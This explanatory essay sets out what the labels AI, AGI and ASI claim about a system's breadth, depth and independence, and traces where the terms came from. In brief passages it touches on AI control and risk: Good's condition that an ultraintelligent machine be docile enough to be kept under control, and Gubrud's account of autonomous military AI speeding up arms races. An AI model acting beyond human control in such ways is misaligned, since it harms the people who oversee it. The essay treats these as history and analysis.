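# AI, AGI and ASI: what the three labels claim about a system's breadth, depth and independence

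## What do the labels AI, AGI and ASI say about a system?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broad name for computer systems that do things that would take intelligence if a person did them, such as recognising a face, playing chess or answering a question. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a human can, at human level or above. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. Any ASI would therefore also be an AGI, and any AGI is also an AI. Calling a system AI, AGI or ASI is a claim about what it can do, although people often speak of the three as successive products. Whether the claim is true depends on the definition used, which the speaker may not have given.

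People disagree even about what counts as AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes AI systems, which learn from data or experience how to do a task, from programs that follow a list of instructions. Nearly all modern AI fits this definition because it uses neural networks, enormous sets of numbers that a training procedure adjusts a little at a time until the network scores well. Older programs fit less well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, relied mostly on search and handwritten rules, but few people would deny that it was AI.

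Deep Blue was narrow AI, a system built for one task or a small set of tasks, however well it does them. A narrow system needs new training or new code before it can do anything else. ChatGPT and its rivals are general-purpose because they handle many tasks that nobody explicitly trained them for, and can pick up new ones during a conversation. Some people call these systems narrow too, because their training consists of predicting words. Aguirre answers that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that training on this single task produces a surprisingly general system. That seems right, and it means that a system's range has to be judged by what it does rather than by how it was trained.

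### Breadth, depth and independence

Most claims about AGI and ASI mix three properties that can vary separately. Breadth, which many papers call generality, is the range of tasks a system can do to a stated standard. Depth, commonly called performance in technical writing, is how well a system does a task, usually compared with a stated group of people. Independence, which most of the literature calls autonomy, is how far a system works without a person directing, correcting or approving its steps.

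Breadth and depth depend on each other. A program that attempts every task but meets no standard on any of them has no breadth in this sense. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that the chatbots of the day already were AGI, because generality was the key property and language models could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), agreed that generality was crucial but added a measure of performance. It argued that models that could write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, did not yet have the kind of generality that counts. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also uses both measures, which it calls versatility and proficiency. It describes the AI systems of its time as narrower overall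 than well-educated people but far smarter on some specific tasks. Researchers often call a system "jagged" when it does well on some tasks and poorly on others.

Depth also has to be judged against a particular group of people, and the phrase "human level" does not name one. Aguirre points out that people differ enormously at any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level. And because ability has many dimensions, a system that matched people in some of them would be far above them in others and far below them elsewhere. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the label because they assume different humans, tasks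 or conditions.

Independence ranges from systems that supply information and leave the user to act, to agents, which take actions themselves with little outside input. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and notes that a system gains autonomy only as the people in charge of it direct and check it less. The paper's scheme has four dimensions: autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and "efficacy", its power to change its surroundings. It has no separate scale for performance relative to people. That is a reasonable choice for a paper meant to help regulators, who may care more about the damage an agent can do than about how its performance compares with people's.

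### The model, the system and the product name

Grading a system on these properties requires first deciding what the system includes. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with its tools, memory and instructions. The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the software around the model that passes it inputs, tools and memory in a test or product.

The software around a model, called a harness, can make a large difference to how well the system performs. Aguirre compares a bare model to a person who must produce text at a fixed number of words per minute, without stopping to think or using tools. A harness can lift those limits. Given a mathematics problem, it can have one copy of the model write several solutions, a second check each one, and a third combine the results into an explanation. The system then solves problems more reliably than the same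 model would in a single pass.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing, favors grading the whole system over the bare model. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a result for the bare model would not show how the product performs. Burnell and colleagues admit that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system can search the internet, a test of how much history it has in memory ends up measuring its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues ask that, at a minimum, the people the system is compared with get the same tools.

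The same caution applies to any benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A benchmark score describes a model in a particular harness, and users of the product may never see that level of work. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as better at its task than at least nine in ten skilled adults. They thought it might perform a full level lower in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures. Some people had begun selling good prompts online.

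For these reasons, a product name is not enough to classify a system. Claude 3.5, a model that Anthropic sold in 2024, answered typed questions in a chat window. With the right harness, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe, it could also look at screenshots of a computer, move the cursor and click. The chatbot and the agent used the same network but had quite different levels of independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that the profile of a single underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and setting.

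Product names can also mislead people about which model they are using. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it sold one underlying model under two names, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. When users asked Fable about certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A person judging Fable 5 from one long conversation could therefore have been judging two models without knowing it.

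### Five systems on three properties

Familiar machines show how far the properties can come apart.

| System | Breadth | Depth | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Faster and more accurate than any person | None: a person enters every step |
| Chess engine | One game | Above the best human player | Picks its own moves, within a game that a person starts |
| Self-driving car | Driving, often only in certain places and conditions | Comparable with skilled drivers or better, where it works as intended | High: steers, brakes and chooses a lane with nobody at the wheel |
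| Chatbot | Nearly any subject that a user can type about | Uneven: above all people at some tasks, weak at others | Low: replies, then waits for the next message |
| Agent that works for hours | As wide as its model and tools allow | Uneven, and small errors can add up over a long job | High: plans, acts and checks results with little human input |

Neither depth nor independence is enough to make a machine intelligent. A calculator does long division better than any person, yet Morris and colleagues class calculator software as "Non-AI". A fully automated car needs no supervision to drive, but it cannot draft a letter. Morris and colleagues would expect a car that could drive itself anywhere to rank among the best 1% of drivers or above all of them, and would still call it narrow.

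The chatbot and the agent may contain the same model, in which case they start out with similar breadth and depth and differ mostly in independence. Agents have done some large, long-running jobs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, mentions a run that translated a program of about 500,000 lines between programming languages in under two weeks, and another in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

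Work of that length requires a lot of depth. Aguirre calculates that if a job takes 20 steps and every one must be right, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes the job correctly only about half the time (0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times is 0.54). For a job of 200 steps, the chance falls to about one in 400. For even odds on the longer job, the system would need to get each step right 99.65% of the time. The calculation assumes that nobody, including the agent, catches a mistake, and an agent that tests its own work can do much better. Still, it shows why a chatbot that gives good answers may not make a good agent, and why breadth and depth do not guarantee independence.

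### The "Levels of AGI" matrix

The best-known attempt to chart breadth and depth together is the matrix that Morris and colleagues published in November 2023 and revised in September 2025. Its two columns show breadth. "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while "general" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. The rows show depth as levels of performance, defined by percentiles. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people in the reference group.

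| Level | Standard | Narrow column: examples | General column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | "Competent AGI": empty |
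| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": empty |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI": empty |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | "Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)": empty |

On this chart, ASI is the top cell of the general column, which is for systems that do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is in the same row and differs from ASI only in breadth. Morris and colleagues hold that it does this better than the world's top scientists, but because this is only one task, they call it "Superhuman Narrow AI".

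Level 1 of the chart compares the system with an unskilled human, while Level 2 and above compare it with adults who have the relevant skill. A test of English writing, for example, would compare it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "Competent" a higher standard than it sounds, because the system has to perform at least as well as half of the adults who can program or read a balance sheet, rather than half of all adults.

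Every cell in the right-hand column from Level 1 to Level 4 contains the letters AGI. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the closest match to what most earlier writers meant by the term. They place the *Noema* argument of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at "Emerging AGI". They put the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, nearer to "Exceptional AGI". A headline that some system "is AGI according to DeepMind's levels" could therefore refer to anything from an unreliable chatbot of 2023 to a machine in the top 1% of experts at most things.

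*Levels of AGI* placed those chatbots as of September 2023, when it rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that the paper's 2025 revision still had AI at "Emerging", though current systems are already superhuman at reading text and recalling information and know more languages than any person. Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the matrix, define AGI as "Competent AGI". Their 2026 report describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so on their account the "Competent AGI" cell is still empty because models lack breadth.

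The matrix grades AI on five levels of depth but only two of breadth. Stockfish, which plays only chess, shares a cell with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, because three board games still count as narrow. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this binary treatment of generality and proposed five levels instead. The objection is a good one, because today's AI would have to gain range to reach the next cell, and a chart with two columns cannot show that progress.

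### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

To earn a rating in the general column, a system must reach that level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks. A lot hangs on that word. Imagine a test with ten tasks, on which a system stands at these percentiles of skilled adults:

99, 99, 95, 90, 70, 55, 40, 30, 20, 5

Six of the ten scores are at or above 50, the standard for "Competent", so the system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half. If "most" means nine in ten, the same system does not qualify, because it falls short on four tasks and only one shortfall is allowed. It would instead be rated "Emerging", provided that it at least matches an unskilled person on nine of the tasks.

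More generally, if a system must reach the standard on *k* tasks out of ten, its rating depends only on its *k*th score when the scores are ranked from best to worst, as above. That score is 55 for six tasks, 40 for seven and 20 for nine, so the system passes if six tasks are required but fails if seven or more are.

High scores at the top of the list therefore have no effect on the rating. Suppose the developer improves the system until the 70 becomes a 99. The system now does half of the tasks at or above the Expert standard, but its rating stays the same under either rule. To become Competent under the nine-in-ten rule, it would have to raise the 40, the 30 and the 20 to at least 50, while the 5 could stay as it is. The average score of 60.3 sounds like that of a slightly better than average professional, but hardly any of the ten scores are close to it.

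Even the lenient rule depends on what the testers count as one task. If they split the weakest task into three related ones, and the system does equally poorly on each, it now passes six tasks out of twelve. It loses its rating because the rule requires more than half.

Morris and colleagues know that they have not specified the proportion. They give a 90% rule as an example but hesitate to fix a number, and they call the choice an open research question. They expect the figure to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without doing everything well, and because broad but imperfect ability would still have large effects. Judging by these remarks, the system with the ten scores above is not a Competent AGI.

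However, their paper could be quoted accurately both for and against calling the example an AGI. In the same discussion, they write that a system that passes "the majority" of a future AGI benchmark, including new tasks that testers add, can for practical purposes have the corresponding rating. The example would qualify by that standard. They also write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Read strictly, that would let a critic disqualify the example because of its 5.

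Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, avoid the problem by proposing a profile instead of a single grade. They would test a system on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and publish the share of a human sample that it beats on each. In their view, a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. If the ten numbers above were such a profile, a reader would see four weaknesses and could decide which ones matter for the job. The drawback is that a profile does not fit in a headline or a contract.

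### Aguirre's definition puts independence inside

Morris and colleagues leave independence out of the matrix and grade it as autonomy on a separate scale of six levels. They stress that people may build an AGI and choose not to let it run on its own. Aguirre, by contrast, reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and defines it as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which corresponds to depth.

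Under this definition, a system with only two of the properties is a different kind of system from an AGI, not a nearly complete one. A self-driving car has independence and depth in one domain, while a chatbot has breadth and a good deal of depth but needs a person's input at every turn. In March 2025, Aguirre thought that only humans combined all three. An agent that works for hours on varied jobs comes much closer to combining them, and how close depends on how unevenly it performs and how often a person has to step in.

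Aguirre also sets a much higher standard of depth. For him, full AGI does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He concedes that no single person meets this standard, which better describes a large group of top experts. "Competent AGI" requires only matching the median skilled adult on most tasks. Aguirre's closest term is "human-competitive" general-purpose AI, and his examples include OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5. Six months later, Morris and colleagues revised their paper and listed no system as Competent AGI. This doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed with Aguirre about the models, because he compares models with the average human, while Morris and colleagues compare them with adults who already have the skill.

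Each definition suits its authors' purpose. Morris and colleagues want to compare models and track progress, which is easier if a model's grade stays the same when a company changes a setting. Aguirre wants to single out the systems he considers dangerous. He argues that people are so effective because they combine the three properties, and that systems combining all three would allow companies to replace people wholesale. He proposes strict liability for developers of such systems. A definition that left out independence would put a closely supervised research assistant in the same class as a system that runs a company.

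Aguirre's version is hard to apply to a system that performs at the 99th percentile on nearly every cognitive task but whose developer requires a person to approve each action. In the matrix, this system is an Exceptional AGI with or without the approval step. Under Aguirre's definition, its classification depends on whether "autonomous" describes what the system could do alone or what people allow it to do alone. His table of terms describes a system *capable* of working autonomously, which suggests the first meaning. But he also recommends building "Tool AI", powerful systems that engineers deliberately keep under human control, and he places these outside the overlap, which suggests the second. If permission is what matters, a developer could move a system in or out of the category by removing or adding an approval step.

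## Who coined the terms, and what did they mean by them?

Before Aguirre, the editors of the book that gave the AGI research field its name made independence part of the term's meaning in 2006, and OpenAI did the same in 2018. But "artificial intelligence" began in 1955 mainly as a claim about breadth. The idea of a machine far above human ability had its own name more than thirty years before the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence".

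### The Dartmouth proposal

In early 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer seminar of about ten people. *Dartmouth workshop*, an encyclopedia article on the event, credits the written proposal that followed with introducing the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy wrote the proposal with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

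In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in one summer.

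This is a claim about breadth, since "every aspect" leaves nothing out. The topics they listed run from language and networks of artificial neurons to the role of randomness in creative thought. They did not say how well a machine should do any of it, so a program that handled human problems at a beginner's level would still have counted as progress. They touched on independence only when discussing self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. They suspected that the computers of 1955 were too slow and had too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of existing machines.

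Wang (2007) explains in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide to the field, that most AI researchers turned to problems in particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general problem had proved so difficult. They kept calling their work AI, so the term came to cover chess programs and systems for medical diagnosis. Anyone who still wanted to build a machine with broad abilities needed another term for it.

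### Ultraintelligence and superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

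Good's definition sets both breadth and depth at their maximum. An intelligence explosion would require much less breadth, because a machine that beat every engineer at designing machines could in principle start one even if it was useless at writing poems or settling quarrels. Independence is not part of the definition, but Good plainly had it in mind when he added the condition about docility, because a machine that never acted without permission would not need to be docile.

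Thirty years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up much the same idea under the name "superintelligence". In a draft from December 1997, he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. He kept this wording in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). The definition sets a very high standard of depth, since a system must surpass the best people by a wide margin. It also requires nearly total breadth, including wisdom and social skills, which are much harder to test than mathematics. It doesn't require independence, so a machine that only answered questions would be a superintelligence if its answers were good enough.

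Bostrom did not require a superintelligence to be artificial. It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue. In *FAQ*, a message to an internet mailing list, Bostrom (1998) added a human brain with extra circuitry. By then he had also said explicitly that a superintelligence might or might not be conscious, a point missing from the definition in the 1997 draft.

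Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence in two ways. In one, it greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The other, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted in a lecture, covers intellects that greatly outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom concedes that this is vague, and it requires much less breadth, since "many" domains is far fewer than "virtually all". A system that surpassed every expert in mathematics, programming and law,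 but could not tell when it had offended someone, might meet the second definition but would fail the 1998 one, which includes social skills.

Wilks had little patience with the book's warnings. He remarked that Joseph Weizenbaum, who had warned the public about his early chatbot ELIZA, had at least built it first.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Between Good and Bostrom, the philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" for a claim about whether computers have minds, rather than how well they perform. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) contrasts two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. According to "weak" AI, the computer is a powerful tool for stating and testing hypotheses precisely. According to "strong" AI, a computer with the right program really is a mind. It literally understands things, and its program explains how people understand them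 too.

Searle did not object to weak AI. He defined strong AI to refute it, and his main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People infer, without being told, that he did not eat it, and Schank's program could draw the same inference. Supporters of strong AI held that the program therefore understood the story.

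Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with a large stock of writing in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. People pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses a rulebook in English to choose which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he sends out are answers. Eventually he and the people who write the rules become so good at this that his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

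At Berkeley, Searle heard the reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders replied that his head would then contain two systems, one of which understood Chinese. Searle thought this assumed what they had to prove, because their only evidence for that system was that the answers were right.

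Strong AI in Searle's sense is very different from AGI, whether or not his argument succeeds. He grants that the machine performs perfectly, so no test score could show whether it is strong AI. The program he discussed at most length was narrow, but it would have been strong AI if it had understood its restaurant stories. On his view, even a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would not be strong AI if all it did was run a program.

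The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the same phrase, "strong AI", to describe breadth. In an article for *Forbes*, excerpted in the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he described strong AI as machine intelligence with "the full range of human intelligence". He contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which he defined, in a passage quoted by Mike Treder, as machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks. His examples of narrow AI included programs that route email, diagnose heart disease and land aircraft. His definition excludes a chess program that loses to most people, which the usual definition would count as narrow AI.

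Kurzweil expected the hardware for strong AI to be cheap by about 2020. He estimated that matching all the regions of the brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, a hundred times what IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer could do in 2005. Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 1998, multiplying the brain's 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 100 quadrillion operations a second. A method based on the human retina gave him a figure a thousand times lower. Such estimates measure how much computing a brain might do, not what a machine with that much computing could do. Benchmarks for general ability hardly existed, but people could at least try to calculate the brain's speed.

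### Gubrud's AGI was a military technology

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland contributed it to a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. He feared that self-copying assemblers and advanced AI would each set off an arms race, and that together they would do so with "breathtaking swiftness".

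He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not resemble the brain or be conscious. What mattered to him was whether they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine or a factory, flying a plane, analysing intelligence data or planning a battle.

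Gubrud measured breadth by the range of jobs in which a machine could stand in for a person. He set depth at roughly human level, although he doubted that machines would stay there for long. A machine that could reason like a person would also never tire or lose concentration, and it would have immediate access to databases and fast calculation. Its owners could copy it without spending twenty years educating each copy. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence", he wrote, would probably be to surpass human capability. If that is right, superhuman AI could arrive almost as soon as the first AGI.

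The danger Gubrud described depends on independence, although his definition doesn't list it separately. During the Cold War, he argued, the people who built and operated the weapons limited the scale of the contest. Even people convinced that the enemy was evil got tired, made mistakes and went home to rest, and they resisted "being herded into senseless wars". A fully automated military would not have these limits, and leaders could order it into action without delay or resistance. If factories could build more factories, it could also expand very fast, and a country that started one doubling late would face an enemy with about twice its forces. Each side would therefore feel pressure to start first. Gubrud concluded that countries would ultimately need a single system of international security.

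Few AI researchers seem to have noticed Gubrud's paper. About five years later, a group of them settled on the same term, "artificial general intelligence", and the man who did most to spread it had not heard of Gubrud's use of it.

### A book first called "Real AI"

In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would be controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was not real, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but soon decided it was better than the alternatives.

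Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, remembers a more collaborative decision. He said in an Intel podcast interview that he, Goertzel and Legg tried out different ideas for the title and chose this one together in 2002. *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019), a blog post, summarises an earlier account by Voss in which the same three people selected the term. The accounts are consistent if Legg proposed the phrase and the others agreed to it. Goertzel claims only to have "sort of" commissioned the term and then spread it around the world.

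Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with Kurzweil's existing term, "strong AI". First, its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built good narrow systems, such as Deep Blue, which Goertzel pointed out played chess rather well. Second, philosophers were also using "strong AI" in Searle's sense. Goertzel describes this as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, people should assume that it has one. Searle's own version is slightly different, because it is a claim about what programs are, and he rejected it. But Goertzel was right that readers could not tell which meaning an author intended.

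"AGI" had the advantage of resembling "AI", and it recalled the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel has since criticized all three words. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he hoped to build more than tools. No real system is completely "general", because each will be better at some problems than others. Nobody is entirely sure what "intelligence" means, and Legg and a colleague collected more than seventy definitions of it.

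Sources also disagree about when Goertzel and Pennachin's book came out. Goertzel and Voss both give 2005, and *Origin of the Term AGI* gives 2007. The publisher, Springer, dates the hardcover to November 30, 2006, and the e-book to January 17, 2007, with a 2007 copyright. The book therefore first appeared in 2006, and people who date it to 2007 are probably following the copyright date.

The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* uses the new term for systems that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new ones. These systems also have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control". This description covers breadth and independence but sets no standard of depth, such as matching or beating people. The opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further. Its first page imagines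 a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", although the editors had avoided the term "strong AI" partly because of its link with minds.

Voss asked for even less depth. His August 2002 essay, *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, with more intelligence needed for more complex and novel situations, and deals mainly with abilities at "roughly animal level". Learning mattered most to him. In the Intel interview he agreed that ChatGPT could do far more kinds of task than older programs, but denied that it was on the way to AGI because its underlying model does not change in response to new information. A child who knows very little but can learn is closer to what Voss means by general intelligence than a system that knows a great deal but cannot learn.

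### The field that took the name

About 40 researchers attended a workshop on AGI in 2006. Mainstream AI was not very receptive, according to Wang, and the group started its own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Many of its members regarded AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because people working on specific problems had taken over the old name. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", rather than one able to solve every kind of problem. This definition treats breadth as a capacity to learn, which a test of a system's existing abilities would not measure.

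The new field had no agreed way to measure success. Brandon Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, wrote that when people asked AGI researchers what they were trying to do and how they would know they had done it, the researchers had to answer that they did not yet know. The goal of building AGI could also be awkward to admit in public. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind that year, spoke at a conference in San Francisco about approaches to building AGI. An article on the website of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, says he stalled before saying the word.

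### Narrow, general, super

No one has established who coined the abbreviation ASI or when it was first used. Good wrote of "ultraintelligence" and Bostrom of "superintelligence", both without "artificial". By 2006, Goertzel and Pennachin had paired "narrow" with "general" in their opening chapter, but without a third term.

Tim Urban probably popularized the full series of terms in early 2015 with a long two-part essay on his blog, *Wait But Why*, which sorted AI into artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), AGI and ASI. Others may well have used the three abbreviations before him. *Anxious Avenue vs. Confident Corner* (2015), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, had recommended the essay by February 12. By 2023, the abbreviation ASI also appeared in the Levels of AGI matrix.

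Having three terms in a row made it easy to treat levels of ability as stages in time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Jerome Glenn told the United Nations that the initial conditions for AGI would determine whether artificial superintelligence evolves to benefit humanity. In his account, AGI develops into ASI. Bostrom's definition does not require that order, since a superintelligence could in principle come from brain tissue, with no AGI before it.

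*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, uses superintelligence, AGI and strong AI interchangeably to mean an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant or useful domains. This is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but Voss had used AGI to mean something closer to an animal.

### OpenAI's Charter

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter, a short statement of its principles, that gave AGI its best-known corporate definition. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, quotes the charter's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each phrase in this definition changed the older meanings in some way, and the term later mattered a great deal in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

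OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" makes independence a condition. Goertzel and Pennachin had also required independence, but by "autonomous self-control" they meant that a program directs its own thinking. OpenAI's definition is about work, so autonomy more naturally means doing a job without supervision. OpenAI did not say how autonomous a system must be and, like Aguirre, left it unclear whether the system must be allowed to work alone or only be able to.

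The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" sets a standard of depth, which the founders of the AGI field had not done. This standard is higher than Gubrud's, because his systems only had to "rival" the brain. But the Charter does not specify which humans a system must outperform, whereas Bostrom had specified the best human brains.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" defines AGI by how much of the economy's work it can do, rather than by a range of mental abilities. Gubrud had also used work as the measure, but only in industry and the military. OpenAI extended it to all work of economic value, apparently including physical work, so a highly intelligent program without a robot body might not qualify. In its own briefing, METR instead defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of *non-physical* work at an expert level.

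"Most" is also ambiguous. Suppose office work takes up 40% of a country's working hours but earns 60% of its wages. A system that outperformed people at all office work but no physical work would do most of the country's work by value but less than half of it by hours. The word "valuable" suggests counting by wages, but wages change. If machines can translate documents for almost nothing, translation loses most of its market value, and the work that stays expensive is work that machines still can't do. OpenAI did not give a date for the prices, so anyone applying the definition would have to choose one.

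The Charter definition is easier to connect with observable facts than anything in the 2006 book, because economists can study jobs and wages, but nobody knows how to test whether a program has worries. But the Charter leaves out learning, which Voss thought essential, and it refers to "systems" in the plural without saying whether any one of them has to be general. A company could build a separate program for each of a thousand occupations, none of which could learn another's job. If those programs worked unsupervised and outperformed people at most paid work, they would arguably meet the Charter's definition, though Goertzel and Pennachin would have called every one of them narrow.

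## How many kinds of task make an intelligence general?

The AGI field began without an agreed way to measure breadth, and OpenAI's Charter did not include one. Several researchers have since proposed measures. One adds up an agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate. Another uses the kinds of test that psychologists give people, and a third counts the moves a system needs to master an unfamiliar game. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so whether an AI counts as general depends partly on the measure used.

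### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, they define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head. An intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

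Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and π is the agent.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
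- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

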